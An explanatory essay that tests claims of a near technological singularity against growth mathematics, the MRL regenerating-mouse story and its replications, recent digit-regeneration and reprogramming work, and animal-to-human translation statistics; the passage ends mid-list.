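# Do advances in computing and medicine show that a technological singularity is near?

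## What the claim says, and what counts as acceleration

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee human affairs after it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it refers to a point at which a formula stops giving a usable answer, as in division by zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded an early use in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about change so rapid that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity".

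Since the 2000s, people who expect a singularity soon have based their case on decades of exponential improvement in computers and on striking biomedical results in the laboratory, such as mice that regrow lost tissue. Whether either supports the expectation depends on what "singularity" means. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and found three main groups among them: an explosion of machine intelligence, a point beyond which prediction fails, and accelerating change in general.

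### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster than the last. The statistician I. J. Good described such an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

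In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later broke the reasoning into three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than the cleverest human, and that will lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way. Chalmers allows that the first step may take centuries and each of the others decades, so a reader can accept all of Good's argument and still reject a singularity in the 2040s.

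Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more concerned with the people trying to see past the event. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction writer who had noticed that writers in his genre could no longer extrapolate very far before reaching something unknowable. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also held that superhuman intelligence is essential to the singularity, and that without it even very fast technical progress would only produce a glut of riches. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the last is biomedical, and it concerns intellect, so a treatment that regrows fingers or adds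 twenty years of life would be valuable but would not be on his list.

The third version, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the one that relies on trend data. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself tends to rise. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) gives two mechanisms. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, which produces exponential growth. As a technology becomes better value, people also spend more on developing it, which adds a second layer of growth. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, by which he means AI that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test (conversing by text so that judges cannot tell it from a person). He predicts the singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence by joining their brains to computers.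 He repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

Leaders of AI laboratories now apply the word "singularity" to the present. In August 2026 the Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that we are already in it, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential". The article defined the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, a much weaker requirement than Vinge's. It also reported that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. The leaders' statements may therefore be true by Axios's definition without being much evidence of a singularity by Vinge's. Vinge had allowed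 for this kind of confusion in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), which contrasted a "hard takeoff", completed in a very short time, with a "soft" one that lasts years and whose beginning and end are debatable.

"Near" also needs a definition, and "within about twenty years" is a fair one because it includes Kurzweil's date of 2045 but excludes the centuries that Chalmers allowed.

### The argument in steps

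In the 2024 book Kurzweil puts cheaper computing and better-understood biology side by side as trends that feed the same transition. He cites a fall of about 99.997 percent in the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2005, expects a digital revolution in biotechnology to cure diseases, and concludes that we are on schedule. Spelled out, with a step that often goes unstated, the argument and the evidence for it look like this:

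| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Computing improves exponentially | Long series on the speed and price of hardware, and on the effort behind them |
| 2. Biology is becoming an information technology, so medicine will improve in the same way | Long series on new drugs, research costs and life expectancy |
| 3. Striking results show this happening | Case reports of single breakthroughs, and studies of how often such results reach patients |
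| 4. (Often unstated) Progress feeds back on itself strongly enough to raise its own growth rate, or AI crosses a threshold that starts such a loop | Measurements of AI capability and of AI's share in research; economic models |
| 5. Therefore a singularity is near | All of the above, and the record of earlier forecasts |

The genome figure is not enough to support step 2. A 99.997 percent fall in price means that the same money pays for reading about 33,000 times as much DNA. But to develop a cure, researchers must also work out what the DNA does, find a way to change it safely, and test the result in people, and none of these tasks necessarily gets cheaper at the same rate.

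Steps 1 to 3 could all be true without step 5 following. Exponential growth never reaches a singular point, however long it continues, and Kurzweil agrees. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008), a hostile piece by a philosopher, nevertheless presents the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential growth. Step 4 is in the table because the argument needs something to connect steps 1 to 3 with step 5.

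Kurzweil fills part of it with a threshold. In 2001 he put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He granted that hardware is necessary and not sufficient. Chalmers pressed the same point harder: the bottleneck has been software, he thought, so extrapolating hardware is a poor guide to the arrival of human-level AI. (He also said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, which looks cautious now.)

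Trend data is also limited because, as Sandberg notes, estimates from historical data assume that the singularity comes out of a large process already under way. Good's loop starts only when a machine is good enough at designing machines, so a century of price data from before then can probably neither support nor refute it. A takeover does not strictly require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear" version, in which machine ability rises at a constant pace from far below ours, attracts little notice, and then passes through the fairly narrow human range. Steady progress therefore does not rule out a dramatic change, though it fails to show the acceleration that Kurzweil's law asserts.

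### Steady growth and its straight line

A quantity x grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so that the amount added per year is a fixed fraction r of the current amount (dx/dt = rx). The solution is x = x0 · exp(rt), where x0 is the starting level. It is finite at every date and doubles about every 0.69/r years. If x doubles every two years, it is 1,024 times larger after twenty years and about a million times larger after forty.

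Acceleration, in the useful sense, is a rise in the growth rate itself, so that doublings take less and less time. Yearly additions that keep getting bigger are acceleration only in the everyday sense, which also covers a savings account earning a steady 3 percent.

A logarithmic chart shows whether growth is steady or accelerating. Equal vertical distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the solution gives log x = log x0 + rt, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A straight line therefore shows steady growth, however steep it is, and growth is accelerating only where the line bends upward.

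Kurzweil writes that in the early 2020s we entered the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve, but an exponential has no such part. On an ordinary chart it looks nearly flat and then seems to shoot up, but the apparent corner moves to a different year if the vertical axis is made taller or shorter. A quantity that has been doubling all along can still become large enough to matter to people in a particular year, and this may be all he means.

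Kurzweil's two accounts of computing differ on this point. In the 2001 essay he plotted 49 machines and saw a bend: speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing. In 2024 he described the long-run trend as a "roughly straight line", with a doubling about every sixteen months and a gain of about 11,200 times since 2005. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in 2001 would have given a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the two series may not select machines in the same way. Still, by his own later figures, computing has grown enormously since 2005, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking.

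Another of his figures needs no bend at all. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, because the pace doubles every decade. Count each decade at the pace reached by its end and the sum is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on, up to 10,240, which comes to 20,460. But a pace that doubles every ten years is ordinary exponential growth with a ten-year doubling time. (It also assumes a unit in which one can measure "progress", and nobody has an agreed one.)

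In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, with progress doubling in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them would be over 28 years after the first began. The premise that the pace doubles each decade has a milder consequence. If the pace rises smoothly, successive equal amounts of progress, each worth twenty years at the starting pace, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Those intervals shrink, but their total grows without limit, so there is no final date. Any exponential produces equal steps at shrinking intervals, so showing acceleration requires evidence that the doubling time itself is shrinking.

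### Growth that reaches infinity, and growth that levels off

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. Its equation is dx/dt = kx^(1+e), with k a positive constant and e greater than zero. Divide both sides by x and the growth rate is kx^e, which climbs as x climbs. The solution reaches infinity at a finite time:

t* = 1/(e k x0^e)

Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so the doubling times form a shrinking series with a finite sum. If e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. Chalmers quotes this series from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, who in 1996 imagined human-level AIs designing their own processors. In his scenario, every doubling of speed takes two years of the AIs' working time, but the AIs work faster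 after each doubling.

The result is sensitive to e, as a first doubling of two years shows:

| e | Each doubling, compared with the last | All doublings over after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | equally long | never |
| 0.1 | 7 percent shorter | about 30 years |
| 0.5 | 29 percent shorter | about 7 years |
| 1 | half as long | 4 years |

The formula runs out within twenty years only if each doubling is at least a tenth shorter than the one before. Such a small change is hard to see early on. After ten years, the curve with e = 0.1 has completed just under six doublings, against five for the plain exponential. A noisy series or a change in what people measure could easily hide this difference or create a false one.

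In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed, to his surprise, that any exponent even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, though a later one. He also found that growth can accelerate without producing a singularity. Under the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so x follows a double exponential but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x again reaches infinity in a finite time.

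Kurzweil's law describes double-exponential growth. It assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially at a fixed rate, independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why spending should not rise with knowledge, since richer and better-informed societies can buy more computers. He notes that any such feedback would give the model a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil resisted this stronger conclusion, saying in an exchange that Sandberg reproduces that he found it difficult to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds.

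No physical quantity becomes infinite, and some people dismiss the whole idea for that reason. Sandberg replies that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists read as marking the limits of the theory. On that reading, an infinity in a growth formula would mark a date by which some other process must have taken over. We cannot tell from the formula whether that process is a transformation or a shortage of electricity.

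Many real processes run into a ceiling much earlier. S-shaped, or logistic, growth follows dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. When x is 1 percent of K, the relative growth rate is 99 percent of r, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The rate falls to 90 percent of r when x is 10 percent of K, and to half of r at the halfway point, after which the yearly additions shrink too. Early data can therefore fit an exponential well even if the ceiling is not far off.

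Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019, and he counted chips as the fifth in a series of computing methods that began with electromechanical calculators. He argues that a new method takes over as progress in the old one slows, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. The four past transitions are evidence that a fifth may come, but not of when. Successive S-curves also produce acceleration only if each new method improves faster than the one it replaced.

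## Case reports: mice that regrow tissue

Growth curves draw on decades of data, but the biomedical side of the argument usually rests on single striking laboratory results. Old results are the best to examine because other people have had time to check them. In the summer of 2005, newspapers reported on a mouse that could regrow its heart, toes and tail, and at least one enthusiast took it as proof that progress in general was speeding up.

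### The "miracle mouse"

The mouse belongs to an inbred strain called MRL (Murphy Roths Large). Laboratories often punch a small hole in a mouse's ear to identify it, and in ordinary mice the hole stays open for life. In the 1990s Ellen Heber-Katz, an immunologist at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, noticed that the holes in her MRL mice had closed. Her group reported in 1998 that holes 2 mm across filled in within four weeks, and that the new tissue had cartilage, hair follicles and glands but no scar.

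Heydemann (2012), in *The super super-healing MRL mouse strain*, reviewed what biologists then knew about how these mice regrow tissue. When an ordinary mouse's ear is wounded, a thin sheet called the basement membrane forms under the new skin by the fifth day and stays there, and a scar follows. In an MRL mouse the sheet lasts only about a day, probably because the wound contains more of the enzymes that break it down. A blastema, the mass of growing cells from which animals such as salamanders rebuild a lost part, then forms under the new skin. Consistent with this account, an amputated amphibian limb stopped regrowing and scarred when researchers introduced a basement membrane into it.

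Heber-Katz and her colleagues next froze part of the heart's right ventricle with a cold probe. In *Heart regeneration in adult MRL mice* (2001), they reported that the damage healed extensively within 60 days, with much less scarring than in ordinary mice. Scientific American's *Mouse Study Suggests Mammalian Heart Can Heal Itself* reported that as many as 20 percent of the MRL heart cells had divided, compared with less than 3 percent in ordinary mice.

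Four years later The Times of London ran a bigger story, which also appeared as China Daily's *Hope rises as mice regrow organs* (2005) on 30 August. It reported that the mice had now regrown hearts, tails, joints and toes, including the toe joints. Ordinary mice given liver cells from MRL foetuses could also regrow tissue, and still could six months later. "The only organ that did not grow back was the brain," Heber-Katz told the reporter. She was due to present some of the work at a Cambridge conference on ageing the following week, and China Daily added that she planned to write a research paper on it. Readers therefore saw the toe and tail results before any journal had reviewed them, in the same paragraph as older results that had already been reviewed.

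On 1 September 2005, the Kurzweil Library, Ray Kurzweil's news site, published the opening paragraphs as *‘Miracle mouse’ can grow back lost limbs*, without commenting on exponential growth. A blogger, jwbats, commented on it the same month in *The Future Of Organ And Limb Regeneration*.

### A blogger's inference

The post's reasoning is common, though few people write it down so openly. The blogger already believed that worldwide progress was accelerating exponentially when the news came of mice that regrew organs. Mice are genetically very close to us, so the blogger reasoned that the result would probably carry over to people, who would then need only "wait a few weeks" after losing a limb. The news also came shortly after a big advance in nanomaterials, and the blogger concluded that readers were "witnessing the implications of exponential growth".

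If one mammal can regrow a complex tissue, it is harder to maintain that mammals cannot, and the shared genes give reason to hope. But estimating how fast the field is advancing requires dates, and the dates in the post were wrong. jwbats put three years between the closed ear holes and the "latest breakthrough", but the ear paper was seven years old by then and the heart paper four. The shortened timeline makes progress look faster than it was.

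The mice came from ordinary breeding, not genetic modification. Breeders trying to produce a large mouse had crossed four older strains, one of which, called Large, supplied about three quarters of the ancestry. They did not notice that the mice could also regrow tissue. The post also called the mice engineered, as did a headline it quoted, and described it as remarkable that "a small number of genetic modifications" had been enough. China Daily added to the confusion by opening its story with scientists who had "created" the animal, although the second page named the strain and explained how the ear holes revealed its healing ability.

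This mistake matters to the claim that biology is becoming an information technology. The mice's ability to regrow tissue was an accident of breeding that someone spotted while looking at ear tags, so it is hardly evidence for the claim. If someone in 2005 had instead known which genes to change and had written regeneration into a genome, cheaper reading and writing of DNA might well have made the next such feat quicker.

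### What later tests found

Heydemann lists nine published studies that repeated the ear result with very similar outcomes, six of them without Heber-Katz as an author. Leonard, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Allogeneic Bone Marrow Transplant from MRL/MpJ Super-Healer Mice*, saw a somewhat weaker effect. After four weeks, the 2 mm holes had shrunk to 0.73 mm in MRL mice and 1.34 mm in an ordinary strain, which means about 87 percent and 55 percent of the area had closed. Four more weeks made no significant difference. The ability is also surprisingly local. In four separate studies, skin wounds on the backs of MRL mice healed no differently from those of ordinary mice and formed scars.

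The evidence on the heart is mixed. Contrary results appeared before the newspapers took up the story. One group described scars in MRL hearts in 2004, and another reported in 2005 that the hearts failed to heal. Both had interrupted the heart's blood supply, as a heart attack does, whereas Heber-Katz had used a cold probe, so all three findings could have been correct. Robey and Murry then tried both kinds of injury and found no regeneration after either (*Absence of Regeneration in the MRL/MpJ Mouse Heart Following Infarction or Cryoinjury*, 2007). Another team found that mild surface injuries healed but severe ones did not.

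Podolak-Popinigis, Górnikiewicz and colleagues (2015), in *Transcriptome profiling reveals distinctive traits of retinol metabolism and neonatal parallels*, cited four papers that reported scarless healing of the heart and five that found little or none. Smiley, Smith and colleagues, in *Increased fibrosis and progression to heart failure in MRL mice*, reported the opposite of what the headlines had claimed. Heydemann suggests several possible reasons for the disagreement, including differences in the microbes in animal houses, the feed, the animals' sex and age, and the depth of the injury. One of these may explain the conflicting results and vindicate the 2001 finding, but an effect that appears in only some laboratories is still a long way from a mouse that regrows its heart.

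Whether a mouse can regrow part of a toe depends on where the cut falls. A digit has a small bone at the tip, the third phalanx, and a longer one behind it, the second. Mice of ordinary strains can regrow the tip if the cut passes through the middle of the third phalanx or beyond it. Some children can do the same. *Regeneration and Regrowth Potentials of Digit Tips in Amphibians and Mammals* (Choi, Meng and colleagues, 2017) cites reports from the 1970s of young patients whose fingertips grew back after doctors treated the wound conservatively instead of covering it with a flap of skin. In documented cases the shape, the fingerprint and the sense of touch returned. A report that a mouse regrew its toe may therefore describe nothing unusual. The 2005 claim went further because it included joints, and the last joint lies behind the tip.

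In *Dynamic changes after murine digit amputation* (2009), Gourevitch, Clark and colleagues from Heber-Katz's own laboratory cut the digits of adult mice halfway along the second phalanx. Neither the MRL mice nor two other strains regrew them. A large blastema formed at the stump of the MRL digits, but its cells died and it disappeared. In younger mice cut through the tip, where regrowth is normal, MRL digits grew faster for three weeks but had lost their lead by the fourth. Heydemann describes these younger mice as newborn, while Choi and colleagues describe them as four weeks old. For amputation through the second phalanx, then, the published result contradicts the newspaper account.

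Newspapers left out half of the result about injected cells. In 2004 the Wistar group reported that foetal liver cells from MRL mice passed on the healing of frozen hearts to ordinary mice, but not the closing of ear holes. Leonard and colleagues tested whether bone marrow could pass on the healing of knee cartilage. They destroyed the marrow of ordinary mice with radiation, replaced it with MRL marrow, and made a small wound in the cartilage. On a 14-point scale of repair, MRL mice scored 11 after eight weeks and ordinary mice 7. Ordinary mice with MRL marrow did worse than those that had kept their own, while MRL mice with ordinary marrow healed about as well as before. The experiment doesn't refute the earlier heart result, which used foetal liver cells, but it counts against marrow transplants as a way to pass on the healing. They would have been the most convenient treatment because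 doctors already know how to perform them.

The researchers had also suspected in 2005 that the mice might live longer, but the animals were only 18 months old. In a later survey of 31 strains, MRL mice had shorter median lifespans (557 days for females and 645 for males) than the other 30 strains (703 and 701). The MRL mouse is prone to autoimmune disease, which may be part of the reason.

In 2005 Heber-Katz thought that about a dozen genes controlled the trait. By 2012 researchers had linked it to regions on almost every mouse chromosome but had not identified any particular gene as responsible. The best lead came from Heber-Katz's group in 2010. MRL cells contain unusually little p21, a protein that normally holds cells back at a checkpoint before they copy their DNA and divide. Mice engineered to lack the p21 gene closed their ear holes as well as MRL mice did. Unlike the MRL strain,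 these mice had one deliberate genetic change, which reproduced one part of the effect. They also develop a disease that resembles lupus.

### The ear and the digit in 2025 and 2026

Research on ear healing moved from studying one strain of mice to treating ordinary ones. A researcher reported in 1953 that rabbits close holes in their ears, but for decades nobody could explain why mice do not. Podolak-Popinigis and colleagues found a clue in MRL mice, whose genes for processing vitamin A are unusually active. In *Regenerative Drug Discovery Using Ear Pinna Punch Wound Model in Mice*, Sosnowski, Sass and colleagues (2022) describe injecting ordinary mice with retinoic acid, which the body makes from vitamin A. Two weeks of injections helped at first, but then the holes began to widen again. Three weeks greatly improved closure.

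In 2025 Wei Wang's group in Beijing published an explanation in *Science*. They compared rabbits with mice and traced the difference in ear regrowth to *Aldh1a2*, the gene for an enzyme that makes retinoic acid. After an injury, the gene becomes much more active in rabbits but not in mice. When the researchers supplied retinoic acid or activated the gene, the mice regrew the missing part of the ear. This result is better than anything from 2005 because it explains a difference between species and shows how to undo it. But it followed years of work that had already implicated retinoic acid, and it is still limited to the ear.

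The advance in digits came from Ken Muneoka's laboratory at Texas A&M University. In *Digit regeneration in mice is stimulated by sequential treatment*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) amputated digits halfway along the second phalanx, the level at which the MRL mice had failed. They let the wound close and, four days after the amputation, implanted a tiny bead carrying FGF2 (fibroblast growth factor 2), which caused the cells at the stump to form a blastema instead of a scar. Five days later they added a second bead with BMP2 (bone morphogenetic protein 2), a protein that prompts cells to become cartilage and bone. In the university's press release, Muneoka described this as a two-step process of first shifting the cells away from scarring and then supplying the signals that direct what they build.

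Both steps were necessary. BioTechniques' *Can mammals regrow lost limbs?* reports that with FGF2 alone, the blastema never matured and eventually shrank away. Mice given both proteins regrew the missing end bone, "albeit imperfectly," as Yu and colleagues put it, and some bone formed in the wrong place. They also formed a growth plate, the zone from which a young bone lengthens, which suggests that the digit was repeating embryonic development. The paper's preprint also reported regrown joint tissue and a regrown sesamoid, a small bone beside the joint.

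Accounts of the experiment disagree about the age of the mice. The researchers operated on the third day after birth, but Diabetic Foot Online's *From Scar to Salamander* (2026) announced that adult mice had regrown their digits. *FGF8 induces bone and joint regeneration at digit amputation wounds* (2025) explains that when an adult mouse's digit is cut at this level, the stump heals much like a broken bone, forming a collar of cartilage that turns into new bone. A newborn forms no such collar, and its stump still contains a growth plate, so the digit grows and heals at the same time. A treatment that works in a developing digit may therefore fail in an adult one. Rozenbaum (2026), in *Unlocking the power of limb regeneration with mouse models*, described a complete digit with bone, joints, ligaments and tendons, but acknowledged later in the article that it did not perfectly match the original.

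In the FGF8 paper, a related growth factor restored bone and joint in newborn mice. A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 dealt with FGF8 together with the SP genes, which help turn it on in the limbs of embryos. The pairing makes biological sense because, as Choi and colleagues had noted, FGF8 and one of the SP genes are active both at the edge of an embryo's limb bud and in the cap of skin over a salamander's stump. Several lines of research have thus led to the signals that build limbs in embryos.

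In one respect, a great deal has changed since 2005. Nobody understood the MRL mouse's trait or could give it to another animal at will, whereas the 2026 experiment used two known proteins on a timetable that other laboratories can follow. It may also explain the older failure. In 2009, the MRL digits formed a blastema and then lost it. FGF2 alone produced a similar result in ordinary mice, and BMP2 got them past that stage. The parallel is only suggestive, because the MRL mice in the 2009 experiment were adults. ScienceAlert's *Mammals may have a hidden limb regeneration ability we never knew about* reports that BMP2 is already approved for use in reconstructive surgery and that FGF2 is on its way to approval.

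Otherwise the field has not advanced. The work is still in mouse toes, and what grows back is defective. Despite its headline, Diabetic Foot Online makes clear how far this is from helping a patient of 68 with diabetes, failing kidneys, poor circulation and half a foot missing. The size, the blood vessels, the damaged nerves and the infections are all different problems. Rozenbaum expects better wound healing before regrown limbs. Muneoka was modest in the university's account, Texas A&M (2026): "Now we have a model to begin figuring out how."

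His laboratory has published on this subject since 1995, when it described the regrowth of digit tips in foetal and newborn mice. In 2003 it reported on a bone-forming protein that restores this ability in foetuses, and in 2010 on a similar protein in newborns. The 2026 paper continues this programme thirty-one years later, at a more difficult level of amputation. Diabetic Foot Online describes the progress as stepwise, "one signal at a time", which seems right.

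### Partial reprogramming reaches a patient

None of these mice has led to a treatment that has been tried in people to regrow a body part. Another line of research has reached at least the first dose in a person, and it is a better example than the MRL mouse for people who expect fast progress in medicine.

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA. A skin cell differs from a nerve cell in which genes are active, and that pattern also changes with age. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University showed that four genes, *Oct4*, *Sox2*, *Klf4* and *c-Myc*, can return a mouse's skin cells to a state like that of an early embryo. This is very useful in a dish but dangerous in a living animal, because a cell that loses its specialised identity can start a tumour. When a Spanish group switched on all four genes in mice in 2013, the mice developed tumours.

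In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on a few of the embryonic genes for a limited time to make old cells behave like younger ones without losing their identity. In 2016 a group at the Salk Institute in California did this in short cycles in mice that age prematurely, and the mice lived longer. In 2020 Yuancheng Lu, David Sinclair and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tried it on the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain, which do not normally regrow in adult mammals. They left out *c-Myc*, which has links to cancer, and used a harmless virus to carry the other three genes into the cells. In the treated mice, the nerve fibres grew again after the optic nerve was crushed, and vision improved both in mice with a condition like glaucoma and in old mice.

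ER-100 uses the same three genes. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, developed it to treat diseases of the optic nerve. A doctor injects the virus into the eye, and the antibiotic doxycycline turns the genes on. The announcement that the first patient had received ER-100 came on 9 June 2026.

ER-100 fits Kurzweil's picture much better than the MRL mouse does. Researchers developed it deliberately: they identified the genes, dropped the risky one, chose a carrier and added a switch, which looks a lot like engineering. The target is also broader than any one injury, since ageing affects every tissue, and success in the eye would encourage attempts elsewhere. But the eye is about the easiest place to begin. It is small and closed off, a doctor can treat one and leave the other alone, and ordinary tests can show whether sight has changed. Reaching the whole of a liver or a brain would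 be harder.

Giving a patient the first dose also doesn't show that the treatment works. Regulators allow a trial like this when the animal evidence makes the risk acceptable, and the trial first tests whether the treatment is safe. Researchers find out later whether it improves vision, and many treatments that reach trials fail to show a benefit.

### Why one result cannot give a rate

A single sound experiment can establish that something is possible. One strain of mice showed that a mammal can fill a hole in its ear without a scar, and the 2026 paper showed the same for the end of a newborn mouse's digit. Failures in other tissues do not refute these findings.

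Measuring how fast a field is moving requires at least two results on the same scale and the time between them. Showing that it is accelerating requires at least three results, so that two intervals can be compared. Case reports seldom provide a common scale. For example, there is no common scale for comparing the closed ear holes reported in 1998 with the regrown digits reported in 2026.

Reprogramming looks more promising because its milestones form a single chain, but whether the chain shows acceleration depends on which of two defensible middle milestones one chooses. Restored sight in mice came fourteen years after Yamanaka's genes and less than six years before the first patient, which might look like acceleration. If the middle milestone is instead the longer-lived mice of 2016, both intervals are ten years.

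Breakthroughs can seem to arrive in bunches, as the mice and the nanomaterials did for the blogger, but this doesn't show that progress is accelerating either. Suppose someone follows a hundred fields of science, and each produces one headline result every five years on average, at random and at a constant rate. That person will see about twenty results a year, and about half of all months will have two or more. An enthusiastic reader of science news would feel that progress was accelerating even though its rate hadn't changed.

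The news also reaches people selectively. Anyone who followed this subject only through headlines would have known about the success but none of the failures. Four of the papers that reported no regeneration in the MRL heart appeared in *Cardiovascular Pathology*, the first a year before newspapers covered the miracle mouse.

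## Follow-up studies: how often and how fast animal results reach patients

To find out how typical the MRL mouse is, researchers need a set of promising results that includes those newspapers stopped covering. They usually collect published laboratory or animal research on promising therapies and then track how far each therapy has got, a method described in the study protocol *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*. Medical researchers call the progress from such a result to a treatment that helps people "translation", and the time between two fixed stages of translation a "lag".

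The stages are usually a first study in people, a randomised trial and approval by a regulator. The first study may have only a few patients and no comparison group. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, which makes it much harder to mistake luck or wishful thinking for a benefit. The share of therapies that reach each stage is a base rate, or how often things of a given kind have succeeded in the past.

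### The fate of 367 therapies

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) published a widely quoted count in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. They started from 122 systematic reviews (surveys of the literature that follow fixed search rules) on whether animal-tested treatments had carried over to people. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 therapies, not all of them drugs. For each therapy, the team looked up the first published animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised trial, then checked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the therapy or British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

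Of the 367 therapies, 165 had reached a human study, 132 a randomised trial and 14 approval. Some therapies were still recent, so the main result uses only the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Half of these had reached a human study, 40 percent a randomised trial and 5 percent approval. Among the therapies that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. The slowest approval took 34 years.

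The eye treatment ER-100 reached its first patient less than six years after the mouse paper, which is an ordinary speed by that standard.

The results differ a great deal by disease. The last column of this table gives a measure of agreement between animal and human studies, which Ineichen and colleagues calculated from a smaller set of therapies:

| Disease group | Therapies older than ten years | Reached a human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved | Agreement |
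|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% | 88% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% | 60% |
| Muscles and bones | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% | 67% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% | 66% |
| All diseases | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 86% |

Except for circulatory disease, the disease groups are tiny. The 20 percent for cancer is three therapies out of fifteen. Circulatory disease supplies 59 percent of the therapies but almost none of the approvals, which lowers the overall figure to 5 percent. By subtraction, roughly one in ten of the other therapies won approval. The 5 percent is largely a figure about stroke and cardiac arrest, which matters when applying it to a new treatment for, say, arthritis.

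Testing also doesn't always move from animals to patients in the order the three stages imply. For 49 therapies (31 percent of those with the relevant dates), the first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical trial. Presumably many of these were existing drugs that doctors had already tried on a new disease.

### How 86 percent and 5 percent can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. This does not mean that 86 percent of treatments that work in animals work in people, which would make the 5 percent approval rate very puzzling.

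To get the 86 percent, the team took 62 therapies with at least five published animal studies each, divided the share of human studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive for each therapy, and then pooled the ratios. If a stroke drug does well in eight of ten animal experiments and in seven of ten small studies in patients, its ratio is 70 percent divided by 80 percent, or about 88 percent. If the drug then fails in one large randomised trial, regulators will not approve it, but its ratio only falls to about 80 percent. A drug that succeeded in half of its animal studies and half of its human studies would have a ratio of 100 percent.

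Ineichen and colleagues also used a lenient test for a positive study. They counted a study as positive if its own authors judged it so on any outcome, and they warn that authors tend to present their findings favourably. The share of positive studies fell as designs became stricter, from 79 percent of the animal studies to 62 percent of the clinical studies and 50 percent of the randomised trials. Approval requires more than a positive result, including evidence of safety and usually a sponsor willing to pay for large trials.

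In the table, agreement does not rise and fall with approval. Circulatory disease has the best agreement of the four groups but an approval rate of 1 percent, while cancer has poor agreement and the highest approval rate. The agreement figure for cancer is based on only three therapies, so I would not draw a general conclusion from this contrast, but it is a reason not to treat the agreement ratio as a chance of success.

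Other measures of agreement are also hard to interpret. Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (*Animal to human translation*, 2019) collected 121 references that compared animal and human results and found success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Part of this spread comes from the choice of statistic. From one older comparison of rats and dogs with people, they calculated that positive animal results matched the human results 68 percent of the time, negative ones 79 percent, and all results together 74 percent.

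### Rodent injuries from 1990 to 2010

In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (late September 2026) followed up a narrower field that is closer to regeneration. They collected 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 of experimental treatments for sudden injuries, such as spinal cord damage, burns and lung injuries, in rats, mice and other small animals. They left out treatments that were already routine. For 251 of the studies (20.0 percent), they found evidence that the treatment had progressed to a clinical trial for the same or a related use.

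That figure counts papers, so a treatment studied in many papers is counted many times. Erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, appears in 17 of the studies.

From the 251 studies, Entwistle and colleagues identified 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. They found:

- 3 new drugs approved for the use tested in animals
- 4 approved for that use with some complication, for example because a similar drug had come first
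- 29 approved only for a different use
- 5 approved only in certain countries
- 15 that had definitely failed in trials
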